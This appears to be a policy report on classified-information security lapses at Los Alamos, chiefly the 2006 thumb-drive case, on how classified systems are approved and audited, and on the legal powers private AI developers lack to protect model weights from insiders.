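Poor records can hide a real loss, as they did in 2000, when two drives could be gone from a vault for weeks or months before anyone noticed. They can also cause a false alarm, as may have happened in 2003. False alarms make it more likely that a real loss will stay hidden, because if most missing disks turn out to be clerical errors, staff will start by assuming that the next one is too, and will spend days looking for it before they tell anyone.

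An air gap doesn't help with either problem, just as it wouldn't have stopped Lee from making his last tape. It can even increase the number of disks a laboratory has to track, because staff may use disks to move data between systems they can't connect.

A frontier developer with an isolated training cluster would have to keep track of its storage in the same way. A single portable drive can now hold several terabytes, enough for the weights of a very large model. The cluster would also contain many drives, and technicians would regularly replace the ones that failed. If they sent a failed drive to be shredded and forgot to record it, the company would have to work out whether the drive had been destroyed or was missing, possibly with a copy of the model on it.

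## Open ports and unsupervised work: the 2006 thumb-drive case

In July 2006, an archivist at Los Alamos copied classified documents onto a thumb drive, printed others and took them all home in a backpack. The laboratory learned of this almost three months later, after county police found the material by chance. An inventory wouldn't have revealed the copying, because every original was still in place. The laboratory had the opposite problem in 2004, when it stopped work to find two missing disks. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big nuclear fine proposed for UC*.

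### A year in the vault

Jessica Quintana, 22, worked for a subcontractor and held a Q clearance. From August 2005 to August 2006 she scanned and indexed old technical documents for an electronic archive that weapons designers could search. According to CBS News' *How Nuke Secrets Left Los Alamos*, the material included data from underground nuclear tests, which an expert witness in the Wen Ho Lee case had considered the most valuable secrets.

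She worked in a vault-type room, a secure room where staff both store and use classified material. Los Alamos had 139 such rooms. Hers held a library of classified disks and several racks of classified computers.

On 27 July 2006 she printed some documents, copied others to the drive and took them home, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Contractor Pleads Guilty to Removing Classified Information*. In *Testimony of Michael Anastasio* (2007), the laboratory's director told Congress that she said she was behind on a deadline and wanted to catch up. The FBI's examination of the computers was consistent with her explanation. Her employer laid her off when the project ended in August, before anyone knew what she had done.

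On 17 October, police searched her trailer in a drug investigation aimed at another resident and seized some thumb drives. Two days later they found a document with classified markings on one of the drives and called the laboratory. FBI agents collected a tote bag of printed pages the following evening.

### The controls that should have stopped her

To copy the files, Quintana needed a working computer port. After the Lee case, the Energy Secretary had ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified data to unclassified devices. In November 2006, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* reported that nobody had disabled any of the ports on the classified computers in her vault's racks. Many of the laboratory's other classified work areas also had open ports.

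In March and April 2006, staff complained in an email discussion group that the laboratory had no common way of controlling ports. One wrote that it "would be a simple matter" to plug in a recording device and copy data to it. NNSA's local office received copies of the emails.

The open ports also undermined the air gap, because the same room contained an unclassified computer with working ports and an internet connection. Anyone with a thumb drive could have carried files from a classified machine to that computer and sent them anywhere.

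Locked racks would probably have stopped the copying even with the ports open. The laboratory had bought lockable racks after a security incident in 2002, but officials later decided that those inside vaults could stay unlocked because the computers in them contained no removable media. The officials did not account for devices that somebody might plug in. An administrator also let Quintana and her colleagues open the racks to reset machines, so her colleagues may not have found it unusual to see her there.

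Her job didn't require printing, but the person who managed access gave every user permission to use the classified printer. The room was so noisy that colleagues said they couldn't hear the printer running.

Anastasio found that her escorts had broken the rule requiring them to keep her within sight and hearing at all times. Unnamed sources told CBS News that she had been locked in the vault more than once because nobody knew she was there, and that nobody ever checked her backpack. A search could easily have missed a thumb drive, though it would probably have found a thick stack of paper.

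The vault's security plan was supposed to list the equipment in the room so that officials could judge the risks before approving it. The plan left out the printer, several other devices and three scanners that the subcontractor had brought in. In June 2006, a month before Quintana took the files, administrators from other parts of the laboratory tested the plan and missed both the unlisted equipment and the danger of keeping classified and unclassified machines together.

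Security officers were supposed to check the administrators' work, but in this vault one person did both jobs. The officer responsible for overseeing that person had a network covering 22 square miles and about 150 users, rarely visited the vault, and didn't know about the scanning project.

NNSA's local office was also short-staffed, with the equivalent of one and a half people to review the laboratory's systems and no time to visit them. Another Department of Energy office normally carried out a detailed inspection every two years but hadn't done one for about four. Part of the delay came from the 2004 stand-down and the search for two disks that had never existed. The postponed inspection might have found the open ports.

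### Missing, ignored and contradictory rules

Some of the necessary rules didn't exist. Los Alamos had no policy requiring administrators to lock racks in vaults. The Energy Secretary had sent the laboratories an instruction on ports in 1999, but neither the department nor NNSA had written it into permanent policy.

An administrator also installed one of the subcontractor's scanners without testing it, telling a superior or updating the security plan, although laboratory policy required all three. The administrator hadn't thought it posed a risk.

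The rules could also contradict each other. NNSA policy and the vault's own plan allowed only government-owned equipment on the classified network, but the laboratory's purchasing staff had required the subcontractor to supply scanners. One laboratory official told security officers to list only expensive accessories in their plans and said the instruction came from NNSA, but the NNSA employee who had supposedly given it denied doing so. Another laboratory official said they had to list everything except simple items such as keyboards and mice.

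Los Alamos National Security, a new company partly owned by the University of California, took over the laboratory from the university on 1 June 2006, less than two months before Quintana took the files. The company told the Inspector General that the university had never implemented most of NNSA's computer security guidance, and that the company itself lacked the resources to fix this quickly.

The Inspector General nevertheless concluded that the root cause appeared to be Quintana's deliberate violation of the rules. Anastasio agreed but called this "only part of the story", saying the laboratory's policies were so confusing that employees struggled to make good decisions. His argument explains the scanners better than the open ports, since the discussion group had fully understood the risk from the ports.

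### How much she took

Published counts of the material vary widely. One of the earliest came from a leaked summary of a government briefing, which the watchdog group POGO described in *From One Lab to Another*. A later count, reported by the higher-education magazine Diverse, came from the government's formal notice of violation. *Los Alamos Security Contractor Fumbles Nuclear Weapons Data* (Vaas, 2007), an article about another security lapse, gives the largest number of pages.

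| Source | Storage devices | Documents or pages |
|---|---|---|
| POGO, October 2006 | At least three drives | 408 documents on the drives; 228 pages printed on both sides |
| Inspector General, November 2006 | One drive | Several hundred printed pages |
| Anastasio, January 2007 | Three drives | 228 printed sheets |
| Vaas, June 2007 | Three drives | 1,500 pages |
| Los Angeles Times, July 2007 | Included in the next figure | 431 documents and devices, with more than 1,200 pages |
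| Diverse, late 2007 | A dozen devices, four of them secret | 1,219 pages, of which 1,001 were secret |

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Police seized three drives, but the plea agreement filed by the Department of Justice (2007) mentions only one containing classified information, which would explain the Inspector General's figure. If all 228 sheets were printed on both sides, they held 456 pages, which would fit the description "several hundred". The 1,219 pages probably include files on the drives as well as paper.

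The figures of 408 and 431 aren't directly comparable either, because the second includes devices. The leaked summary is a weak source, since two federal officials told Fox News that it contained "significant errors". The notice of violation is probably the most reliable source because it followed a full investigation, though Diverse doesn't explain why the count changed from three drives to a dozen devices. Vaas's figure of 1,500 pages, given in a description of a congressional inquiry, may be a loose estimate.

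### The plea, the order and the fines

Quintana pleaded guilty in May 2007 to negligent handling of classified documents, a misdemeanour. She faced up to a year in prison but received two years' probation, according to Swartz's *Ex-Los Alamos archivist sentenced*. Anastasio had already disciplined 24 laboratory employees, three of whom lost their posts as computer security managers. He also ended all the laboratory's contracts with Quintana's employer.

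On 12 July 2007, Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman ordered the new company to take 14 corrective actions. *Compliance Order Requiring Classified Information Security Corrective Measures* (Bodman, 2007) gave it 30 days to analyse every security deficiency on record at the laboratory since 1999, and until December 2008 to have all its classified computer systems reapproved. The company could be fined up to $100,000 per day for each violation of the order.

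Quintana had been trained in the security rules, and the company's own analysis had found that Quintana broke at least 11 requirements. But the order also listed reliance on "administrative rather than engineered security controls" among the underlying causes. This means relying on a rule against using thumb drives, for example, instead of a port that won't accept them.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Lab closing out Security Compliance Order* (December 2008) reported that the compliance work was nearly finished, but GAO's *Information Security* (2009) still called for better protection of the classified network.

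The day after Bodman's order, NNSA used its powers under the Atomic Energy Act to propose fining both managers. It sought $3 million from the university, the largest penalty the department had ever assessed, and $300,000 from the new company. Investigators blamed the university for creating the weaknesses and the company for not fixing them.

The university replied that it hadn't been the sole manager when Quintana took the files and that she had worked for a subcontractor. NNSA's *Final Notice of Violation* (2007) kept the fine at $3 million. The university began to seek court review but settled in December for $2.8 million and accepted responsibility for the violations, according to NNSA (2007). The company paid its $300,000 fine.

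The proposed $3 million was more than half of what the university had earned from managing the laboratory in 2006. It was much less than the $300 million that the House of Representatives cut from the laboratory's $2.2 billion budget in 2007. Diverse described that cut as a sign of exasperation over repeated security problems.

### Workstations with nothing to plug into

The quickest remedy was to close the ports, and by January 2007 Los Alamos had physically disabled more than 5,800 USB ports and 1,400 FireWire ports, another type of high-speed connection. Staff glued some ports shut and blocked others with locks or software, according to SC Magazine. Software can accept a USB keyboard and refuse a storage device, but an administrator can switch it off, whereas glue is hard to undo.

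A diskless workstation goes further, with a screen, a keyboard and working memory but no drive for storing files. When a scientist turns it on, it loads its operating system over the classified network from a central server in a locked room. She opens and saves her files on that server, and the workstation's memory empties when she turns it off. If its ports are also closed, she can't plug in her own drive. The laboratory also has far fewer disks to sign out, count and destroy.

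POGO said it had urged the weapons laboratories to adopt "media-less" computing since 2001. Los Alamos had a diskless project under way by mid-2006, but Anastasio said it lacked the money to complete most of it. Neither his testimony nor Bodman's order gave a completion date, and when Livermore and Sandia made the change is even less clear.

Bodman did set a date for a related project, the "Super" vault-type room, which had to be running by 28 September 2007. Los Alamos wanted to move classified data from many scattered vaults into a few such rooms, run by professional security staff. Scientists would reach the data from workstations elsewhere on the classified network.

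Even a perfect diskless system wouldn't have stopped Quintana from printing. It also can't stop someone from photographing a screen, or from remembering a secret and later typing it into an ordinary computer. On 19 January 2007, officials of the company running Los Alamos shared classified information about nuclear material over unsecured email. A week later, federal reviewers reported that every vault at the laboratory met the new requirements for ports.

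Closing ports would protect an AI company's model weights more than it protects weapons documents, because nobody could usefully print, photograph or memorise the weights. A one-terabyte model printed at 5,000 numbers a page would fill 100 million pages. A researcher could still remember a training method.

Administrators would remain a serious risk to both, because they need to copy files to make backups and repair servers, so someone independent has to check their work. After Quintana's case, Los Alamos began counting how many of its security officers were also administrators. With about 80 per cent of its organisations reporting, 62 per cent of the people identified could have been supervising their own work.

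## How classified systems are approved and inspected

Before a laboratory can process classified data on a computer system, a federal official must consider the system's weaknesses and formally accept the remaining risk. This acceptance is called the authorization to operate, or accreditation in older documents. Several groups of inspectors then check whether the system is as secure as documented. In 2009, auditors found significant weaknesses in the classified network at Los Alamos, although the laboratory had just put every system on it through reapproval.

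### From a security plan to a signature

When a laboratory wants to add a cluster to its classified network, its staff first write a system security plan, which describes the cluster, who will use it and how the staff will protect it. They judge how much harm would follow if someone stole the data, altered it or made it unavailable, and choose protections, known as controls, to match. One control might limit each user to the files they need, and another might record every login. The cluster can also inherit controls from its surroundings, such as the building's guards, and its owners don't have to prove separately that those are in place.

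Testers then check whether the controls work. Any fault they find should go into a plan of action with a repair date and an estimate of the resources needed. The authorizing official reviews the security plan, the test results and any unfixed faults, then approves the system, approves it with conditions or rejects it.

The Department of Energy (2024) sets out the current rules in Order 205.1D. The authorizing official who approves a system must be a federal employee, so the company that runs a laboratory can't approve its own computers. The official can also waive a security control. New officials need relevant training or experience and have 60 days to complete the department's own course, so in principle they could approve a system before finishing it. The department's chief information officer sets the standards for delegating this authority and can revoke any delegation that breaks them.

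If the laboratory can't fully prevent spies from reading its computers' electromagnetic emissions, a designated authority has to accept the remaining risk in writing.

An authorization lasts until it expires or a significant security change requires a new one. The department allows extensions of up to a year for only a few reasons, such as a plan to retire the system or a delay in replacing major equipment. While the authorization is in force, staff must keep monitoring the system, know what normal network traffic looks like, investigate alerts, and test their emergency plans every year. The order also calls for penetration tests, in which friendly experts try to break in, and for larger exercises that pit attackers against defenders. The organizers of those exercises report the results to the authorizing official.

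### The standards behind the order

All the department's classified systems count as national security systems, which have their own government-wide rules. The Committee on National Security Systems, which the Defense Department chairs, writes those rules, building on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) describes how the national documents relate to each other.

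| Document | Issued by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Order 205.1D (April 2024) | Department of Energy | The department's cybersecurity programme, including authorization |
| Supplemental Directive 205.1A (September 2024) | NNSA | Basic cybersecurity requirements for NNSA and its contractors |
| Policy 22 | Committee on National Security Systems | Managing risk across a whole organisation |
| Instruction 1253 | Committee on National Security Systems | Rating a system's sensitivity and choosing its controls |
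| Special Publication 800-37 | NIST | The steps of the approval process |
| Special Publication 800-53 | NIST | A catalogue of controls |

NNSA has its own directive because of a law Congress passed in 1999. That June, a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by the former senator Warren Rudman, had published *Science at its Best, Security at its Worst*, which called the Department of Energy a dysfunctional bureaucracy. The panel didn't believe the department could reform itself, and proposed moving the weapons programme into either a semi-autonomous agency within the department or a wholly independent one.

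Congress chose the first option, and NNSA began work in 2000. Its administrator can set policies for the agency unless the Secretary of Energy disapproves them. Congress wanted clearer management of the weapons programme, but the change also gave the laboratories a second set of rules to follow. In March 2007 the department issued a manual on protecting classified systems. NNSA took until May 2008 to tell its sites how to apply it, according to GAO, and its office at Los Alamos told the laboratory to use NIST's guidance instead of the existing policies.

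NNSA's founding didn't end the lapses either. The missing disks of 2003 and 2004 and the thumb-drive case of 2006 all came after it.

### Who checks the laboratories

The laboratory's own staff test its systems first. NNSA's field office at each site oversees the contractor day to day. At Los Alamos, that office had to carry out a comprehensive cybersecurity survey every year, using tests and direct observation as well as documents.

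The department's Office of Enterprise Assessments also inspects sites, independently of the people who manage them, as the Office of Independent Oversight did before it. The department's Inspector General carries out audits and investigates particular incidents. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, does the same for Congress.

Inspectors further from the laboratory are more independent, but they visit less often and have less power to act on what they find. GAO and the Inspector General can embarrass a laboratory and recommend changes, but neither can shut down a computer. The field office is close enough to notice problems early if it has enough staff. In February 2009 the Los Alamos office had the equivalent of two full-time staff to oversee the laboratory's cybersecurity, only slightly more than at the time of the thumb-drive case. NNSA officials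 told GAO that the office needed four, but the office's manager said it didn't need any more.

### Los Alamos after the compliance order

Los Alamos reapproved all its classified systems, as the Energy Secretary had ordered in 2007. In January 2009 NNSA's local office confirmed that the laboratory had met all the order's requirements on time, and the government imposed no further fines.

Between November 2008 and July 2009, GAO's auditors examined five important systems on the laboratory's classified network, which had about 3,800 users and more than 3,900 computers and other devices. They read the laboratory's documents and ran their own tests for weaknesses.

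| Requirement | What Los Alamos had done | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks | Revised the assessments for its classified systems | Four of the five plans admitted that staff hadn't evaluated every known threat; the fifth used an outdated method |
| Write security plans | Written one for each system | The plans left out certain technical controls, in areas where the auditors found weaknesses |
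| Test the controls | Tested them every year and run automated scans | The auditors' own tests found numerous weaknesses that the laboratory had missed |
| Plan repairs | Set up a new tracking process | There were no repair plans yet for 104 weaknesses that the laboratory had found itself |
| Prepare for a breakdown | Written some recovery plans | Only one of the five systems had a complete plan with recent testing |
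| Train staff | Given annual training to all 176 users with special privileges | System administrators didn't have to take any specialised security training |

The auditors also found that Los Alamos didn't always manage passwords securely or encrypt data as NNSA required. Users had more access than their jobs needed. The laboratory recorded successful and failed logins but missed other kinds of activity. GAO left the specific examples out of its public report and put them in a classified version with 21 further recommendations, so outsiders can't judge how easy the flaws were to exploit.

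Ten years after Los Alamos discovered what Wen Ho Lee had done, it still didn't mark the classification of individual files on the network or keep a list of them. It protected everything on the network as Secret Restricted Data, so a missing label didn't give people without clearances access to a file. But the laboratory couldn't tell how many classified files it had or whether someone with a clearance was misusing them.

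The laboratory had isolated the network from outside access, but GAO was concerned that a knowledgeable insider could exploit the remaining weaknesses. The known cases are more consistent with an insider threat than with foreign hacking. GAO noted that every high-profile incident at Los Alamos had involved removable media. The laboratory had responded by moving more of its information onto the network, which made it more important to control what each user could access.

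Part of the problem was that nobody was in charge of the whole network. Each division managed its own computers, and the central cybersecurity group couldn't make divisions follow the laboratory's policies. Some divisions were slower or less careful than others about security fixes, so a well-run machine might share a network with a badly run one.

### The dispute over money

Los Alamos spent about $433 million on the classified network between 2001 and 2008, in 2009 dollars. Supercomputing took $322 million of that and expanding the network took $48 million. The core security programme, which paid for things like security plans, approvals and training, received $45 million, or about a tenth of the total. The true figure was probably higher, because the laboratory couldn't separate some of its management costs from spending on its unclassified network.

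On 27 September 2006 the directors of all three weapons laboratories wrote to NNSA that proposed cuts to cybersecurity would create an unacceptable risk. Police in Los Alamos seized the thumb drives three weeks later. Even after that, NNSA gave Los Alamos only $18 million of the $27 million it requested for cybersecurity on its classified and unclassified systems in 2008. Los Alamos said the shortfall would limit its ability to install patches, investigate incidents and strengthen logins.

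NNSA's chief information officer replied that the agency had based its decisions on the money available and its assessment of risks at each site. That reply is less convincing because the department's independent inspectors had reported in 2007 that NNSA had no formal way to divide the money by risk. Laboratories also have an interest in blaming their failures on a lack of funds, and some of the faults, such as unmarked files, came partly from missing policies.

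### Audits since 2022

In its 2022 report, GAO assessed NNSA and the seven contractors that run its laboratories and plants against six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for risks and having a strategy for continuous monitoring. This time the auditors relied on documents and interviews, so their results are much better evidence of how well the organisations planned their security than of whether a particular computer was secure.

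NNSA had fully adopted four of the six practices for ordinary computing, which includes supercomputers and weapons design systems, and the contractors had fully adopted three. NNSA hadn't fully adopted any of the six for factory equipment and building controls with embedded software. It later estimated that it might have hundreds of thousands of these systems, GAO reported in June 2023.

Three of the seven contractors didn't think their contracts made them responsible for overseeing their subcontractors' cybersecurity. A subcontractor's employee had already been involved in the thumb-drive case. In May 2021 criminals attacked Sol Oriens, a technology company that worked for one of NNSA's contractors, and posted some of its invoices and project descriptions online. The company said it had no sign that the attackers had taken classified information.

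GAO reported that NNSA had not fully carried out any of GAO's nine recommendations by May 2023. GAO has since closed all nine as implemented. It cited the same three policy documents, which NNSA issued or revised in 2024, as evidence for closing three of them. That was reasonable, because those three recommendations asked NNSA to direct its staff and contractors to do certain things, and the documents did so. But the documents don't show how well the contractors followed the instructions.

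Many US nuclear weapons date from the 1970s and 1980s and contain little digital technology, but their replacement parts will contain more. NNSA (2026) describes a ten-year strategy for finding and reducing the risks in those parts and in the equipment that makes and tests them.

DOE's Office of Inspector General regularly publishes figures on the department's unclassified systems. Its 2025 report, *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program*, found that the department, including NNSA, had fixed some earlier weaknesses. Inspectors covered 29 locations, which had closed 19 of 63 recommendations, according to Exchange Monitor. The 44 still open concerned basic matters such as access, training and continuous monitoring. Classified systems could have fewer weaknesses, since they have stricter rules and fewer users, but many of the same contractors run both.

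### Approving a classified cloud

On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that it had set up a cloud system for Secret Restricted Data with Amazon Web Services. It was the first cloud to receive what NNSA calls "enterprise authorization" to process such data. The agency wants to use it to connect its laboratories, plants and other sites and give them shared tools for engineering, simulation and data analysis. It also plans to run some AI work there.

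In its announcement, NNSA didn't name the official who accepted the risk or give the approval's conditions or expiry date. It also didn't describe the controls, the test results, the system's separation from Amazon's other networks, or what access Amazon's employees have. An agency has good reasons to keep a list of weaknesses secret, but the name of the responsible office and the length of the approval seem less likely to help an attacker.

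A shared cloud could speed up approval. If each site can inherit the cloud's controls, its staff need to test only what they add, and a strong team can look after the common parts. This might have helped with the patchwork that GAO found at Los Alamos. But every site would also inherit any flaw the testers missed.

NNSA is under pressure to move quickly too. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, told an Amazon conference that the government could no longer set the pace in AI, and that NNSA couldn't keep up with industry if it took five to seven years to buy technology, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. He didn't say that NNSA had shortened its security tests, and an agency can speed up purchasing by years without doing so. But officials find it harder to refuse approval for a system when their agency needs it more.

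### What an approval measures

Some of the best-known lapses involved arrangements the laboratory had allowed, such as Machine C and the tape drive in Lee's case. The disappearance of the hard drives in 2000 was different, because approving a computer system doesn't keep track of portable objects.

A laboratory can follow every step of the process correctly and still approve an insecure system, because testers usually work from the security plan and are unlikely to test anything it omits. The thumb-drive case and GAO's 2009 findings both show this weakness. The reviewers of Quintana's vault missed its unlisted equipment. The plans GAO read omitted some technical controls, and the laboratory's tests missed flaws that the auditors found by examining the systems themselves.

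An approval shows that somebody described the system, tested at least part of it and took responsibility for the remaining risk, but it doesn't guarantee that the system has no flaws. The laboratory's own tests found the 104 weaknesses that had no repair plans, so the testing was finding real problems. The problem was that the laboratory faced fines if it missed the deadline for reapproval, but had no such deadline for fixing all those weaknesses.

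NNSA generally accepted GAO's findings in 2009, but said that Los Alamos had improved and that it was too early to judge whether the improvement would last. GAO agreed to recommend another assessment a year after the laboratory had carried out the order. GAO hadn't tested the repairs that NNSA reported, so its findings describe the network at the time of its visits and may understate how secure it was later. Defenders can also point out that GAO found weaknesses rather than evidence of a theft, and that outside auditors exist to catch what a laboratory misses. The current order's penetration tests and attack exercises should catch some flaws that a document review would miss, if the testers are free to look beyond the plan.

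A frontier developer could write security plans and hire skilled testers fairly easily. It would be harder to reproduce the role of the authorizing official, who doesn't work for the company that runs the laboratory and can bar an expensive new computer from handling classified data until its problems are fixed.

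## The legal and institutional powers that private AI developers lack

Besides approving the laboratories' classified computers, the government has powers over the people who use them. It can investigate their private lives before they start work, give some of them polygraph tests, and send them to prison for passing on secrets. An AI developer can dismiss an employee, sue a former one, or report a theft to the FBI, but prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

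| Power at the laboratories | Main legal basis | Nearest thing a private developer has |
|---|---|---|
| Information that is secret from its creation | Atomic Energy Act | Confidentiality contracts and trade-secret law |
| Prison for disclosure or mishandling | Atomic Energy Act and Espionage Act | Economic Espionage Act, if prosecutors act |
| Injunctions against publication | Atomic Energy Act | Injunctions against people who misuse trade secrets |
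| Q clearance | Atomic Energy Act and Department of Energy rules | Commercial background checks |
| Polygraph tests | Department of Energy counterintelligence rules | Almost nothing |
| Human Reliability Program | Department of Energy rules | Monitoring of work accounts and devices |
| Fines on contractors | Atomic Energy Act, as amended in 1999 | Damages from a supplier that breaks a contract |
| Armed guards who can make arrests | Atomic Energy Act | Licensed private guards and the local police |
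| Counterintelligence staff who can read intelligence reports | The department's membership of the intelligence community | Corporate security staff and voluntary government briefings |

### Secret from the start

Most government information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, but Restricted Data is classified from the moment someone creates it until the government releases it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this holds whoever produced the information and however they did it. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public sources. The government classified his work, which made it illegal to distribute.

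Trade-secret law gives a company much weaker protection than classification gives the government. The company has to take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and it loses protection once the information becomes generally known. A competitor that develops the same training method independently does not violate trade-secret law.

Contracts bind only the people who sign them. In California, where several of the largest developers are based, courts won't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who changes jobs can't lawfully take files with her, but she can take her general skill, and a court may struggle to distinguish that from knowledge of a secret method.

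The government's ordinary power to classify information wouldn't help a private developer much either. A 2009 executive order limits that power to information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for the government. A model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers would normally fall outside those limits.

### Penalties for people and companies

The Atomic Energy Act allows a life sentence for anyone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Someone who only had reason to believe the disclosure would have that effect faces up to ten years in prison. A laboratory employee who knowingly discloses the data to an unauthorised person, with neither that intent nor reason to believe it would have that effect, faces a fine of up to $12,500 and no prison under the Act.

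Prosecutors can also use the Espionage Act, which covers defence information more generally. It allows up to ten years in prison for keeping such information without authority or losing it through gross negligence. The one count to which Wen Ho Lee pleaded guilty was under this act. Another law punishes people who knowingly take classified documents to an unauthorised place, and in 2018 Congress raised its maximum sentence from one year to five.

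The penalties for stealing from a company are closer to these than one might expect. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person who steals a trade secret can get up to 15 years in prison if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government, and up to ten if the motive was commercial. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that a former Google engineer was convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China.

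The bigger difference is how the law treats carelessness. Prosecutors can charge a weapons scientist whose gross negligence leads to the loss of defence information, but an AI researcher who leaves model weights on an unprotected server has probably committed no federal crime. Her employer can do little more than dismiss her.

Severe penalties are also hard to use if a trial would reveal the secret. A defendant can put pressure on prosecutors by demanding evidence they don't want to disclose, a tactic known as graymail. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets judges decide how much must be disclosed, but Reno and Freeh pointed out that this happens only after an indictment. The government therefore has to bring charges before it knows what a trial would reveal. A company that reports a theft faces a milder version of this problem. Courts can seal its secrets, but it still has to tell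 prosecutors, and probably the defence, what the thief took.

Since 1999 the Department of Energy has also been able to fine contractors for breaking its rules on classified information, as it did at Los Alamos in 2007. This gives managers a financial reason to check the work even of employees who will never be prosecuted. No federal agency can fine a developer simply for losing its own model weights. California's 2025 frontier AI law comes closest, because it requires the largest developers to publish their plans for protecting unreleased weights and allows fines if they don't follow those plans.

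### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

The Atomic Energy Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop someone who is about to break it. In the best-known case, in 1979, the government tried to stop The Progressive, a political magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had put the explanation together from public material and interviews with scientists and Department of Energy employees.

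The government accepted that much of the science was already public, but argued that nobody had presented certain concepts together before. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March, with some reluctance. In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive published the article in its November issue.

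The injunction delayed one magazine for about six months. No appeals court decided whether the government can constitutionally stop someone from publishing a secret he worked out for himself.

A company has weaker legal powers. It can get an injunction against a former employee who took its trade secrets, but US courts are very reluctant to stop a third party from publishing them. In 1999 a federal judge refused to stop a website from posting Ford's internal documents, although she thought Ford could probably show a breach of trade-secret law. An injunction protecting model weights would need to come before publication, because a court can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

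### Deciding whom to trust

An applicant for a Q clearance fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Federal investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. Department of Energy officials then compare the results with government-wide guidelines and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

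The department can suspend a clearance before holding a hearing. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court gave officials wide discretion over clearances, and judges have since generally declined to second-guess their decisions. An employee who loses a clearance can't do classified work, even if the laboratory wants to keep her.

People in some especially sensitive jobs must also join the Human Reliability Program. Most of these jobs involve nuclear explosives or large amounts of plutonium or enriched uranium. Supervisors, doctors and psychologists assess each person every year, and everyone in the programme takes random drug and alcohol tests. A worried manager can take someone off the work immediately. Because the programme concentrates on weapons and materials, a physicist who only writes weapons codes may never have to join.

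Polygraphs are more contentious. The department began screening laboratory employees much more widely in 1999, after the Lee case. In 2003, a National Research Council panel examining the practice considered an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. Setting the test to catch eight of the spies would also flag almost 1,600 innocent people, while setting it to flag only about 40 people in total would let eight of the spies pass.

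The panel concluded that the test was too inaccurate for screening laboratory staff. The department narrowed its programme in 2006, and its rules forbid punishing anyone solely for a bad result. Supporters can still argue that people admit things during testing, as Lee did in 1998.

An AI company could copy some of the best defences against insiders without any new law. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency (NSA) began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks, according to AI Frontiers. The agency also watched staff for unusual behaviour and commissioned independent audits of its security procedures.

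### What a private employer can and can't ask

A company that hires a firm to check an applicant's background needs her written permission, and has to show her the report before rejecting her because of it. The firm can check her degrees, past jobs and court records, but it can't search intelligence files for the name of the person who introduced her to the company.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, or even suggesting, a lie-detector test. An employer investigating a specific theft or similar loss can request one from an employee who had access to what went missing and whom it reasonably suspects, but can't dismiss the employee just for refusing. The Act does not stop the federal government from testing employees of its nuclear weapons contractors for counterintelligence purposes. A similar exemption for employees of Defense Department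 contractors could cover some AI companies, but the government would have to give the test.

Developers also can't treat a whole nationality as a security risk. Civil rights law bars discrimination by national origin, and immigration law protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship. Exceptions apply when a law or government contract requires citizenship, or when a job needs a security clearance, but not when a company acts only on its own fear of espionage.

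Some campaigners want more scrutiny of foreign staff at AI companies. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, told Fox News Digital that these employees' access to sensitive information was a national security threat. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, favour vetting based on individual risk, which they think would let US companies keep hiring the best researchers from abroad. A company has a better chance of defending such vetting in court if it asks everyone the same questions about outside pressures and foreign ties.

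Developers have already done quite a lot within these limits. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its most advanced AI group. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees, and told investors that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities.

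Private AI developers haven't always used the powers they do have. No law had stopped OpenAI from restricting access to its code, but former staff said that anyone who could access it could see the technical details of many projects, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and in August it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work.

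### Guards and counterintelligence

The Atomic Energy Act lets the Department of Energy arm its contractors' guards and authorize them to make arrests for certain federal crimes. The department's rules on deadly force specifically cover the theft or sabotage of a nuclear weapon or special nuclear material. Private guards can carry guns if they have the right state licence, but they usually have no more power to arrest people than any other citizen, and they can't shoot someone just to stop him from leaving with a hard drive.

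Counterintelligence matters more than guards for protecting files. The department's intelligence office belongs to the US intelligence community, so its staff can read secret reports about which foreign services are trying to recruit weapons scientists. They can warn a scientist before a trip and question her afterwards. If they suspect espionage, they have to tell the FBI, which can ask a special court for permission for secret surveillance.

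A developer's security team can monitor work accounts, but it can't tap an employee's home telephone. A developer that hires a former CIA officer gains her experience but not the agency's current intelligence.

An OpenAI case in October 2026 shows how companies depend on the government to search and arrest suspects. Federal agents arrested an engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Searches of his home and devices reportedly turned up similar parts and photographs of other rooms. OpenAI dismissed him, but it could not have searched his home itself. Prosecutors also alleged that he had used an internal AI tool to identify executives likely to meet Saudi ministers. A company might be able to spot that kind of use in its own logs.

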